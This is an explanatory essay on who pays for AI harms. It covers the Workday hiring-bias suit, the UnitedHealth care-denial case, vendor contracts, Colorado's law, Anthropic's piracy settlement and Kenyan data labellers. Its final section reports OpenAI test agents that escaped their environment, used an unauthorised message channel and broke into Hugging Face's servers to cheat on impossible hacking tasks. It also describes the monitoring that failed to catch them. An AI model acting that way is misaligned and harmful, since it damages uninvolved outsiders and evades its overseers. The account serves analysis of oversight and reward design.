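Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, which supplies personnel systems to employers, and was rejected every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

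One of these tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley also alleges that another tool can learn which candidates an employer has disfavoured and recommend fewer people like them. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says they consider "only … job qualifications, not protected traits" (quoted in Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

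Federal discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be such an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they would traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting candidates. She dismissed the alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday finds workers for employers.

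Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its software to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employer could not be liable for intentional discrimination unless it knew. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. Mondaq's *Mobley v. Workday* explains that an ordinary spreadsheet or email program, by contrast, is not an agent, because employers have not delegated any responsibility to it. A tool that only applies an employer's own rule, such as rejecting anyone without a driving licence, would probably not be an agent either.

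This ruling did not find that Workday had discriminated, or even that it was an agent. As in *Garcia*, the judge had to take the plaintiff's allegations as true. Her May 2025 decision on the age claim did not find discrimination either. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) applied a standard close to mere plausibility and only allowed other applicants over 40 to receive notice of the case and choose to join.

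Nobody knows how many people the tools affected. According to Sellers, court filings put the number of applications rejected through Workday's software at about 1.1 billion, and Workday speculated that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. But one person can submit hundreds of applications, and many employers did not use the disputed features. So far, a little over 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit. The plaintiffs also want the court to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability claims (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). A class normally includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out, so these classes could cover far more people.

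Two rulings in 2026 left most of the case intact. In March, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. Two federal appeals courts have taken the same view as Workday, according to HR Dive, so an appeal could still defeat the age claim. Lin also dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma, who had not alleged that the software could detect either condition, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

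In June, the judge allowed a claim that the tools treat signs such as gaps in employment as proxies for disability. She also let applicants outside California bring claims under that state's law, because Workday allegedly directed its conduct from its headquarters there. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse the classes and break up the age group. It argues that most of the 15,000 have no evidence that its AI features ever scored them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it also argues that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged do not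 include it.

The comparison between employers is weaker than it looks, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or get no answer, and that is likely to happen with a fair tool, a biased one or none. It would be more useful to know whether older applicants did worse relative to younger ones where the tools were on. But the age data are missing, and the plaintiffs, who have to prove a disparity, could lose because no one can tell from the records whether the tools were fair.

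Workday also says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so the court would have to examine Workday's role in each job separately. If Lin agrees, few applicants will sue, because each rejection costs them too little to justify a lawsuit. Suppose a biased tool cuts an applicant's chance of getting any one job from 2% to 1%. If the job pays $60,000 a year, the applicant loses about $600 in expected first-year pay. But over 100 independent applications, the chance of getting no offer rises from about 13% to 37%. No single employer caused most of that loss, and the vendor may be the only party connected with all of it. The hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027.

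### The suit over nH Predict

In the case against UnitedHealth, the vendor and its customer belong to the same group. The customer, an insurer, sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. The vendor, Optum's subsidiary naviHealth, developed nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued in Minnesota, alleging that UnitedHealth used the tool to cut off care that doctors had recommended.

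An Optum spokesperson denied that the tool makes coverage decisions, and the company described it as "a guide" to the help a patient may need (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). Optum defended its risk score in much the same way in 2019, and Workday now defends its software by pointing to the recruiters who read its ratings. The success of this defence should depend on how often staff departed from the software's output, which only the companies' internal records can show.

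The complaint attributes a 90% error rate to the tool. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes how posts presenting that claim as breaking news spread in September 2026. The figure rests on an allegation that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If patients appealed 20 out of 10,000 denials and won 18, nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower. But a low appeal rate would mean that a wrongful denial usually costs the insurer nothing.

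The judge has narrowed the case by holding that federal Medicare law overrides several of the state-law claims. Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025) explains that the surviving claims concern breaches of the plans' written terms. The families therefore have to show that UnitedHealth broke its promises about who would decide on coverage, but they don't have to prove that the algorithm is defective.

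In September 2025 the court refused to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the eight named plaintiffs. In March 2026 it ordered UnitedHealth to produce all or some of the documents in six of the seven disputed categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then reset the deadlines for evidence and class certification.

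By August the two sides were arguing over how to measure the loss. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) proposes one measure, the amount customers overpaid for plans that did not deliver what they promised. This would avoid reconstructing each patient's medical history, but it would compensate a healthy customer for a worse policy and might undercompensate a family that had paid for a nursing home itself. UnitedHealth wants to add the defence that courts cannot second-guess premiums filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs object that it could have raised this months earlier.

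The vendor and its customer have the same owner, so they have no dispute over who should pay. Even so, more than three years after the families sued, no court has certified a class, held a trial, or decided whether the company wrongly denied anyone care.

### How contracts move the loss

When the vendor and customer are separate companies, their contract usually determines who finally pays. A liability cap limits how much the vendor owes its customer, often to a sum related to the annual fee. A disclaimer, such as a clause selling the software "as is", withdraws promises about how well it works. An indemnity can protect either firm. Nguyen and colleagues expect vendors and customers to divide the cost mainly by contract, because both are usually companies that can negotiate.

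Suppose a biased hiring tool causes applicants to lose $5 million, and a court would assign 80% of the fault to the vendor and 20% to the employer. Their contract caps the vendor's liability to the employer at $500,000.

| Situation | Vendor pays | Employer pays | Applicants bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm pays its share of the fault | $4 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Applicants can sue only the employer, which claims from the vendor up to the cap | $0.5 million | $4.5 million | $0 |
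| Applicants can sue both, but the employer must reimburse the vendor for anything above $500,000 | $0.5 million | $4.5 million | $0 |
| Applicants can sue only the employer, which has just $1 million of its own | $0.5 million | $1 million | $3.5 million |

The cap does not bind the applicants, because they are not parties to the contract. If they can sue the vendor directly, they can collect its $4 million share even if the contract requires the vendor to pay its customer almost nothing. Mobley's agency theory matters most to applicants when the employer is small or bankrupt.

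A cap also gives the vendor less reason to spend on prevention. If a $200,000 test would cut the chance of this loss by ten percentage points, it would save $500,000 on average, of which the vendor would save only $50,000 and the employer $450,000. An employer that knew about the risk would therefore gain by paying the vendor to run the test, if the vendor agreed. Norhashim, in *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, reports that banks negotiate specific terms with developers because regulators hold banks directly responsible for failures and bias. Other customers may have to accept the standard contract or go without the software.

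The vendor has more reason to run the test if the same fault could affect many customers, because the cap applies to each contract separately. With 100 customers facing the same risk, the test would save the vendor $5 million on average and still cost $200,000. Caps therefore most discourage checks that concern a single customer, such as whether a tool trained on other firms' staff works for a particular employer's applicants.

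Courts can refuse to enforce some of these terms. Norhashim mentions Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act, which limits how far a business can contract out of its liability. But such laws generally give companies less protection than they give consumers, on the assumption that companies can look after themselves.

### Colorado's fault-sharing rule

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will restrict the agreements vendors and customers can make about discrimination claims. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. If such a decision violates the state's discrimination laws, the court must decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer.

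The law also voids any contract term that makes the vendor or the employer cover the other's liability for the other's own discriminatory acts or omissions. In the example, the vendor would pay its $4 million and could not recover it from the employer. The law does not mention liability caps, but a cap would matter much less because the employer would no longer be paying the vendor's share. Both firms may still buy insurance.

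A developer is liable only if the customer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to. If a tool was designed to plan staff training and an employer used it to decide whom to dismiss, only the employer would be liable. This rule might tempt developers to define the intended use very narrowly in the small print, but doing so would not protect a developer that advertised the system for broader uses.

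The rule is a form of proportionate liability, so applicants could lose the share of damages owed by a firm that cannot pay, unless existing law already allows joint and several liability. They would also need evidence about both firms, much of which would be inside the vendor's model. To help, developers must give deployers a description of the training data, known limitations and unsuitable uses. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, deployers must explain the system's role to the person affected. That person can ask for a human review, but only where one is "commercially reasonable".

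Only the attorney general can enforce these disclosure duties, and must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before acting. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for this work in the first year, enough for two-fifths of one employee. Victims can still sue under existing discrimination law. European product liability law, by contrast, does not cover discrimination. The bill exempts most hospitals and health insurers from the disclosure duties, except when they are hiring, but not from the fault-sharing rule.

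The new law replaces a broader one from 2024, which never took effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists what legislators dropped, including mandatory risk management, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care. Colorado will therefore require companies to do less to prevent discrimination, though it will be stricter about who pays after it occurs.

### Whether the deployer or the developer should pay

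Chen (2026), in *Operational Responsibility in AI Governance*, argues that deployers and users should be primarily responsible. He treats an AI system as an instrument and holds that whoever uses it should answer for the result. This approach makes it clear to victims whom to hold responsible, and prevents an organisation from blaming a software company for its own decisions. It also suits products that are safe in one setting and harmful in another. Workday's customers decide whether to switch on each feature, and a cost forecast that misjudges medical need may still be good for setting a budget.

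The argument for making the developer pay is that only it can change the model. Norhashim's roundtable of companies, officials and academics noted that developers are often in the best position to correct a fault that affects the whole system. Developers may also be the only ones who know about its flaws. A hospital that discovered the bias in its risk scores could have stopped using them, but it could not have retrained the program for everyone else. If only customers pay, thousands of them may each have to discover the same fault.

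Deployers can also struggle to check what they buy. Percy and d’Avila Garcez (2026) point out in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* that developers revise their models without a published schedule, so a customer's test may soon be out of date. They compare finding errors in fluent AI output to looking for discoloured pixels in a photograph. Sellers describes Stanford University research showing that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit overall and still systematically screen out some groups, so an audit may falsely reassure even a careful employer.

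Percy and d'Avila Garcez conclude that the leading AI laboratories usually have the most direct control, but that this does not excuse everyone else. That seems right for the cases here, because developers and deployers control different things. The developer should pay for a bad training objective or a known flaw it did not disclose, and the deployer for using a score on people or decisions it was not suited to. Where both contributed, a fault-sharing rule such as Colorado's gives each a reason to act, but joint and several liability would better serve people who cannot afford a long dispute over percentages of fault.

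### When a rule aimed at one firm reduces safety

*Fine-Tuning Games* (2024), by the computer scientists Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, models how a developer and the firms that adapt its technology respond to each other. The developer and a downstream firm first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then invests in a general-purpose AI model, and the downstream firm decides how much to invest in adapting it. Both can gain from contributing, even when one faces much higher costs. With several downstream firms, each one contributes, free-rides on the developer's work or stays out of the market.

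*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by the same three researchers, adds safety and a regulator, who sets a minimum safety standard for one or both firms before they invest. The main result is that a weak standard imposed only on the downstream firm can make the final product less safe than it would be with no standard.

As a simplified example, suppose the developer supplies six units of safety and the downstream firm adds two, for a total of eight. Customers value safety, so each unit in the final product brings each firm $10 million in revenue. The developer's last three units cost it $8 million each. It keeps them because cutting them would save $24 million but lose $30 million in revenue. The downstream firm stops at two because a third unit would cost it $12 million, more than the $10 million it would bring in.

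Now the regulator forbids the downstream firm to sell a product with fewer than seven units of safety. The developer can cut its contribution from six units to three, because the downstream firm must add four to stay in business. Total safety falls from eight units to seven, even though the downstream firm pays for two more units than before. The developer still saves $24 million but loses only $10 million in revenue. The developer benefits only if the downstream firm can still make a profit, since it earns nothing if that firm leaves the market.

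A stronger standard that applies to both the vendor and its customer can leave both better off. If one more unit of safety would cost the firm that adds it $12 million and bring each firm $10 million, neither will add it alone. If the law makes both add one, each pays $12 million and gains $20 million, because it also benefits from the unit the other firm must add.

The first result depends on customers paying for safety, which gives the developer a reason to invest in it before there is any law. But rejected applicants are not Workday's customers, and patients did not buy the risk score. If employers and hospitals pay little extra for fairness, vendors have little voluntary investment to cut, and even a weak rule is less likely to backfire. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the standard. In *Mobley*, the parties do not have the applicants' ages.

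## Training data: payments to authors and claims by data workers

An AI system can harm people before anyone uses it, while its developer is gathering and cleaning text. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, downloaded millions of books from pirate websites, and in November 2026 the owners of some of those books began to receive settlement payments of about $3,000 per book. Workers in Kenya labeled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI so that ChatGPT could filter out such text. They earned $2 an hour or less, and have had no comparable settlement, though some say the work damaged their mental health.

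### Why training was lawful and the pirated library was not

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. They accused it of downloading more than seven million books from pirate collections such as Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, according to Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026).

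American copyright law allows copying without permission if it is fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup applied this test separately to each way Anthropic had used the books.

Alsup found that training was fair use. Claude learned from the books how to produce new text, and the authors did not claim that it had given users copies of their work. They argued that training would lead to a flood of competing books. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write also produces competitors, and that copyright law does not protect authors from such competition. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, because each scan replaced a paper copy.

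The court treated the pirated library differently because Anthropic had kept the files as a permanent collection, including books it decided not to train on, and each file replaced a copy it could have bought. AP (2026) described the ruling as mixed, since it found that training on copyrighted books was not illegal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them.

Under this ruling, a developer that buys a second-hand book for $20 and scans it owes the author nothing more, however much it earns from the model. Any income that writers lose to machine-written text remains an external cost. Other courts may rule differently. Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote in a case against Meta that flooding the market with such text could make training unlawful in many circumstances, although he ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence of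 it.

### How the two sides reached $1.5 billion

In July 2025 Alsup allowed the three authors to represent a class of copyright owners, which expanded the dispute from a few titles to hundreds of thousands. Anthropic asked an appeals court to review that decision. The two sides settled in August, before the appeals court answered and about three months before the trial was due.

Anthropic had a strong reason to settle because copyright law sets damages per work. An owner who registered a book in time can claim statutory damages, a sum within limits set by law, without proving any loss. Without statutory damages, each author would have had to prove the loss from one illegal download, which might be a royalty of a few dollars. The table shows the legal limits multiplied by the 482,460 works in the settlement.

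| Amount per work | When it applies | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Lowest award, if the copier had no reason to know it was infringing | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,109 | The settlement, before fees and costs | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Maximum if the infringement was not wilful | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum if it was wilful | $72.4 billion |

The settlement is about four times the ordinary minimum for statutory damages and 2% of the maximum. Many authors objected that it was too low. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, rejected their objections in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (20 July 2026). She reasoned that the authors could have lost at trial and that even a victory would have led to years of appeals. Courts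 have also questioned whether very large total awards of statutory damages violate a defendant's right to due process.

Whether the authors made a good bargain depends on what a jury would have awarded. At an average of $10,000 per work, the total would have been $4.8 billion. A trial would then have been worth more than the settlement if the authors had more than a 31% chance of winning and collecting that much. Few chose to leave the settlement. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91% of the works, and only 350 valid requests to leave, covering 1,802 works, had arrived on time.

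### Which authors were left out, and who has been paid

The listed works amount to about 7% of the files that Anthropic allegedly downloaded. Some of the other files were duplicates, and the conditions for joining excluded many books. A book needed a standard identification number, and its owner must have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.

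Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) reports that the most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement. Several Italian publishers, for example, asked the judge to widen the list of covered works. She refused, but noted that owners of unlisted works keep their right to sue. For many of them that right is worth little, because an owner who registered the copyright too late, or never, generally cannot claim statutory damages and has to prove an actual loss.

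Owners of listed works gave up only their claims over how Anthropic acquired and copied those works up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over text that Claude produces or anything Anthropic does later, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. It stated that it had not used either collection to train any model it has released commercially, although much news coverage describes the money as payment for training Claude.

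Anthropic was to pay in four instalments, with the last $450 million due in September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* (2026). Its stock market listing on 19 November 2026 brought that payment forward to about 19 December. The following week, owners began to receive the first payments, at $2,203.56 per work for nearly 450,000 works. This was about 70% of the total for each work, and owners will receive the rest after the company's final deposit, according to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

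The lawyers first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million, but the judge awarded them about $101.6 million, an unusually small share at less than 7% of the fund. Because owners never claimed some of the works, those who did file claims should still receive about $3,100 per work after fees.

The settlement money goes to whoever owns the rights, who may not be the author. Self-published authors usually keep all of it, while the default split for a traditionally published book gives half to the publisher. Some publishers are disputing authors' shares for out-of-print books, which delays payment. People who wrote for hire have no claim. Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of *Dungeons & Dragons*, owned about 400 of the books outright and could have kept roughly $1.2 million. It is passing the money on to the writers, according to Entangled Text's *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic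 settlement share on* (2026), but the settlement did not require this.

### The workers who labelled abuse for ChatGPT

A developer can train a program to recognise toxic text by giving it many labelled examples, but people have to read those examples first. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India. Some passages described child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide in graphic detail. The resulting detector helped keep such material out of ChatGPT's answers, as Time's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* reported in January 2023.

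The labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Time reported that OpenAI contracted to pay Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, at least six times as much, although Sama said that this also had to cover its other costs. At $1.32 an hour, a labeller working 45 hours a week would take home about $3,090 in a year, which is about what the settlement pays for one pirated book.

One worker told Time that he had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. "That was torture," he said. The reporters interviewed only four of the labellers, and nobody has published a medical study of the group, so the extent of the harm is unknown. But such harm was foreseeable, because Facebook's moderators had already sued in the United States over similar injuries.

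OpenAI confirmed that Sama's employees had contributed to the detector and told Time that Sama was responsible for their pay and mental health care. Sama said it had offered counselling with licensed therapists, but the workers said sessions were rare and unhelpful. OpenAI chose the kind of text the workers read, while Sama decided how much they were paid and how long they spent reading. Each company could therefore blame a choice the other had made, as a software vendor and its customer can.

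Sama ended the work early, after a pilot project in which it collected images for OpenAI, some illegal to possess in the United States. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* reports that Sama said it was concerned about the content but told employees it was reacting to bad publicity about its work for Facebook. In July 2023 four former workers on the project asked Kenya's parliament to investigate.

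### The moderators' cases against Meta

The main court cases come from people who did a related job for Sama in Nairobi, reviewing Facebook posts. Daniel Motaung, a moderator from South Africa, sued Meta and Sama in 2022. He alleged poor working conditions and irregular pay, and said Sama had dismissed him for trying to form a union. In March 2023 about 185 moderators brought a second case over their dismissal, low pay and damage to their mental health. They also allege that Majorel, the contractor that replaced Sama, blacklisted them.

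The group is asking for $1.6 billion, AP reported. That is slightly more than the entire settlement with Anthropic, and over $8 million per person, but the demand is a poor guide to what a court would award.

Meta mainly argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it had no activities there and did not employ the moderators directly, according to Jacaranda FM's *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings*. The labour court first rejected this argument in February 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in September 2024. These rulings established only that Kenyan courts could hear the cases.

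The moderators won an early victory in June 2023, when a judge called Facebook their "true employer". In *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023), Foxglove, a campaign group that supports the moderators, welcomed the finding as probably the first of its kind. The practical benefit was limited. A judge had banned Meta from laying the moderators off while the case was pending, but they said they went unpaid during that time. DW's *Kenya: Facebook parent Meta not in contempt* reported that the court later found that Meta and its contractors had not been in contempt.

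Settlement talks collapsed in October 2023. The labour court was due to rule on both petitions in February 2026 but postponed its decisions, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). In April it ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, allAfrica reported. They may not receive money soon. The ruling may only have allowed the case to continue, since the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks allegations against companies, described February's postponement as a delay in getting to trial.

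### Why the authors were easier to compensate

The authors' lawyers could prove the case mostly by matching the names of downloaded files with copyright registrations, and the same act of copying had harmed everyone on the resulting list in the same legal sense. By contrast, a labeller with nightmares or depression has to show that the work caused the illness, and each worker's medical history is different. Job applicants suing over hiring software have a similar difficulty, because they must first show that the software disadvantaged them.

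Fixed damages then removed the need to calculate each author's loss. By contrast, Kenyan employment law caps compensation for unfair dismissal at twelve months' pay, which might be less than $5,000 for someone earning $2 an hour. The moderators therefore also accuse the companies of human trafficking and of violating their privacy and dignity. A judge could award more for these claims, but they are harder to prove.

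The authors also sued an American company in its home city. Facebook's American moderators had the same advantage. Like the Kenyan moderators, they worked for contractors and complained of psychological harm. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to more than 10,000 of them, with at least $1,000 for each person and more for those with a diagnosis. Workers can therefore get compensation for psychological harm even when they are employed by a contractor. The Kenyan moderators lacked an American court, which would have spared them more than two years of argument about where they could sue.

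Authors had more bargaining power than data workers, which widened the gap between them. Writers' organisations and more than 170 publishers helped find the owners of the books, and two large law firms spent over 22,000 hours on the case by December 2025 in the hope of a large fee. Many of the moderators in Kenya were migrants. According to a news report cited by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, losing their jobs would force them to leave the country and lose access to its courts.

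A legislature could give data workers a similar advantage by fixing a sum for every hour of exposure to such material without adequate counselling. A worker would then need only a timesheet and proof that the employer had not provided adequate counselling. The sum would overpay workers who were unharmed and underpay those who became seriously ill, unless those workers could also claim their full losses. Statutory damages for books are just as crude, since the settlement pays the same amount for a forgotten textbook as for a bestseller.

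### Did the settlement deter piracy or only put a price on it?

A penalty deters a company if expecting to pay it changes what the company does. A company that would do the same thing again and treat the penalty as a business expense has not been deterred. The Authors Guild says industrial-scale piracy now "carries a hefty price tag", but whether a price is high enough to deter depends on what the company gained.

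Piracy cost $1.5 billion, more than ten times what buying the books would have cost. At $20 a copy, the 482,460 listed works would have come to less than $10 million, and all seven million to $140 million. A company choosing only on cost would therefore buy the books unless it thought its chance of having to pay the $1.5 billion was below about 9%.

Buying and scanning millions of books takes time, which may be worth more to a young company than the books. In September 2025, days before the terms of the settlement became public, Anthropic announced that investors had put in another $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The settlement equaled about 12% of the new money but only 0.8% of the company's value. If the pirated library had made Anthropic 1% more valuable by then, the gain would have exceeded the settlement. Nobody outside the company can say whether it did, but Anthropic has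 said it kept the two collections out of its commercial models, so the benefit may have been small.

The $1.5 billion settlement is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's value at the close of its first day of trading, which the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) put at roughly $1.75 trillion. The sum may still have been substantial in 2025, when Anthropic's annual revenue was running at a little over $5 billion. But a payment large enough to deter a start-up may mean little to the same company once it has grown.

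Some evidence suggests that the threat of liability influenced Anthropic before the authors sued. According to Alsup's ruling, the company had become less enthusiastic about pirated books for legal reasons, and it began buying and scanning printed ones in 2024. Other developers now know what a class action over pirated books can cost. In November 2026 another group of authors sued six AI companies, including Anthropic, over the same pirate libraries. Suits over past downloads cannot show whether companies have stopped downloading pirated books.

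The settlement gives developers no reason to pay for training on books they obtained lawfully. Some authors told NPR that the money was small compensation for what they see as a continuing threat from AI companies (*Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, 2026). Graeber was proud that the authors managed to "get a meaningful number out of them" but hesitated to call the outcome a complete win.

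In Kenya, neither Meta nor OpenAI has had to pay on this scale. Bad publicity had more effect on their contractor, Sama, and harmed some of its workers. Time reported that when Sama stopped working for OpenAI, some of the labellers lost their jobs and others moved to lower-paid projects. In March 2023 Sama left content moderation, citing economic reasons. Its moderators in Nairobi lost their jobs, and Facebook moved the work to Majorel.

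## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

An AI system can also harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left their test environment and entered the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face had no part in the test and did not know about it. OpenAI has since spent millions of dollars' worth of computing time investigating the break-in, and California has sued OpenAI. Neither company appears to have disclosed any compensation for Hugging Face.

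### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI ran the test to find out how dangerous its models could be. It used weaker safeguards than its public products have, because testers cannot measure what a model is capable of if it refuses to attack anything. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe several earlier signs of trouble.

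| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message channel, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July problems did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made an internal service fail | Security staff repaired the service, and testing resumed |
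| From 10 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible | – |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the agents | It began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | – | OpenAI publicly admitted its part |

Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

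In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity. But *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports California's claim that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In both versions, Hugging Face noticed first, and it had published its findings three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

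OpenAI removed the safeguards that make a model refuse because it needed to measure dangerous skills. That need does not explain the lack of monitoring, since watching a model does not stop it from showing what it can do. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It already used this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on this test. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that constant monitoring of agents' logs "sounds like 101". OpenAI later found that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

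Skipping a precaution that the company had already built is hard to defend under the Learned Hand formula, although OpenAI has not said what it would have cost to run the software on this test. The finding may also slightly overstate what the July version would have caught, because it concerns the version OpenAI was using in August, after the incident had shown the company what to look for.

An alert is also useless if nobody acts on it, as happened on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

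### Rewards for tasks that may have been impossible

The agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test, which had 898 hacking tasks. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may have no solution. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message channel during the incident.

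The way developers reward models in training can encourage this. Suppose a task earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the task is impossible, an agent that stops and reports the problem always scores 0, while an agent that searches for the answer key and finds it one time in twenty scores 0.05 on average. Over many tasks, training therefore favours searching for the key. Damage to another company's computers does not lower the score, so it is an external cost.

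OpenAI found a similar pattern in its own records. During one training run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their tools did not work, and some earned high rewards that way. One agent got a high score by copying a piece of software it was supposed to recreate. OpenAI says this may have contributed to the break-in. It has not published an experiment in which a model trained with different rewards behaved better on the same test, so nobody knows how much of the behaviour came from the rewards.

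Many of the agents already had the right answers but kept going because they expected the scoring software to check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the software did not check this, so much of the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI is now adding rewards for agents that recognise a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. In the example, giving 0.2 points for correctly reporting an impossible task would make honesty more rewarding than hunting for the key. But skilled staff must first spend time working out which tasks are impossible. If the developer rewards stopping without this check, it may train its models to give up on tasks that are merely hard. A developer that pays for this work gets a better-behaved model, but many of the benefits go to outsiders like Hugging Face.

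### What the incident cost, and whom

The only part of the bill that outsiders have managed to price is OpenAI's investigation.

| Who bore the cost | What it covered | Known amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Detecting the intrusion, rebuilding machines, replacing credentials, hiring outside investigators | Not disclosed |
| Hugging Face | Exposure of internal data and four private code repositories | No estimate |
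| Hugging Face's users | Replacing access tokens as a precaution | No estimate |
| Other organisations | Checking accounts and systems that OpenAI's agents had entered | No estimate |
| OpenAI | About 3 million GPU hours of investigation | $4 million to $15 million |
| OpenAI | Delayed training and a delayed product | "Significant", according to OpenAI |
| Taxpayers | State investigations and lawsuits | No estimate |

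Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes staff working around the clock. They found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the company's public models and datasets. But the agents had run code on 41 of its servers and copied some private test data into a dataset that anyone could see.

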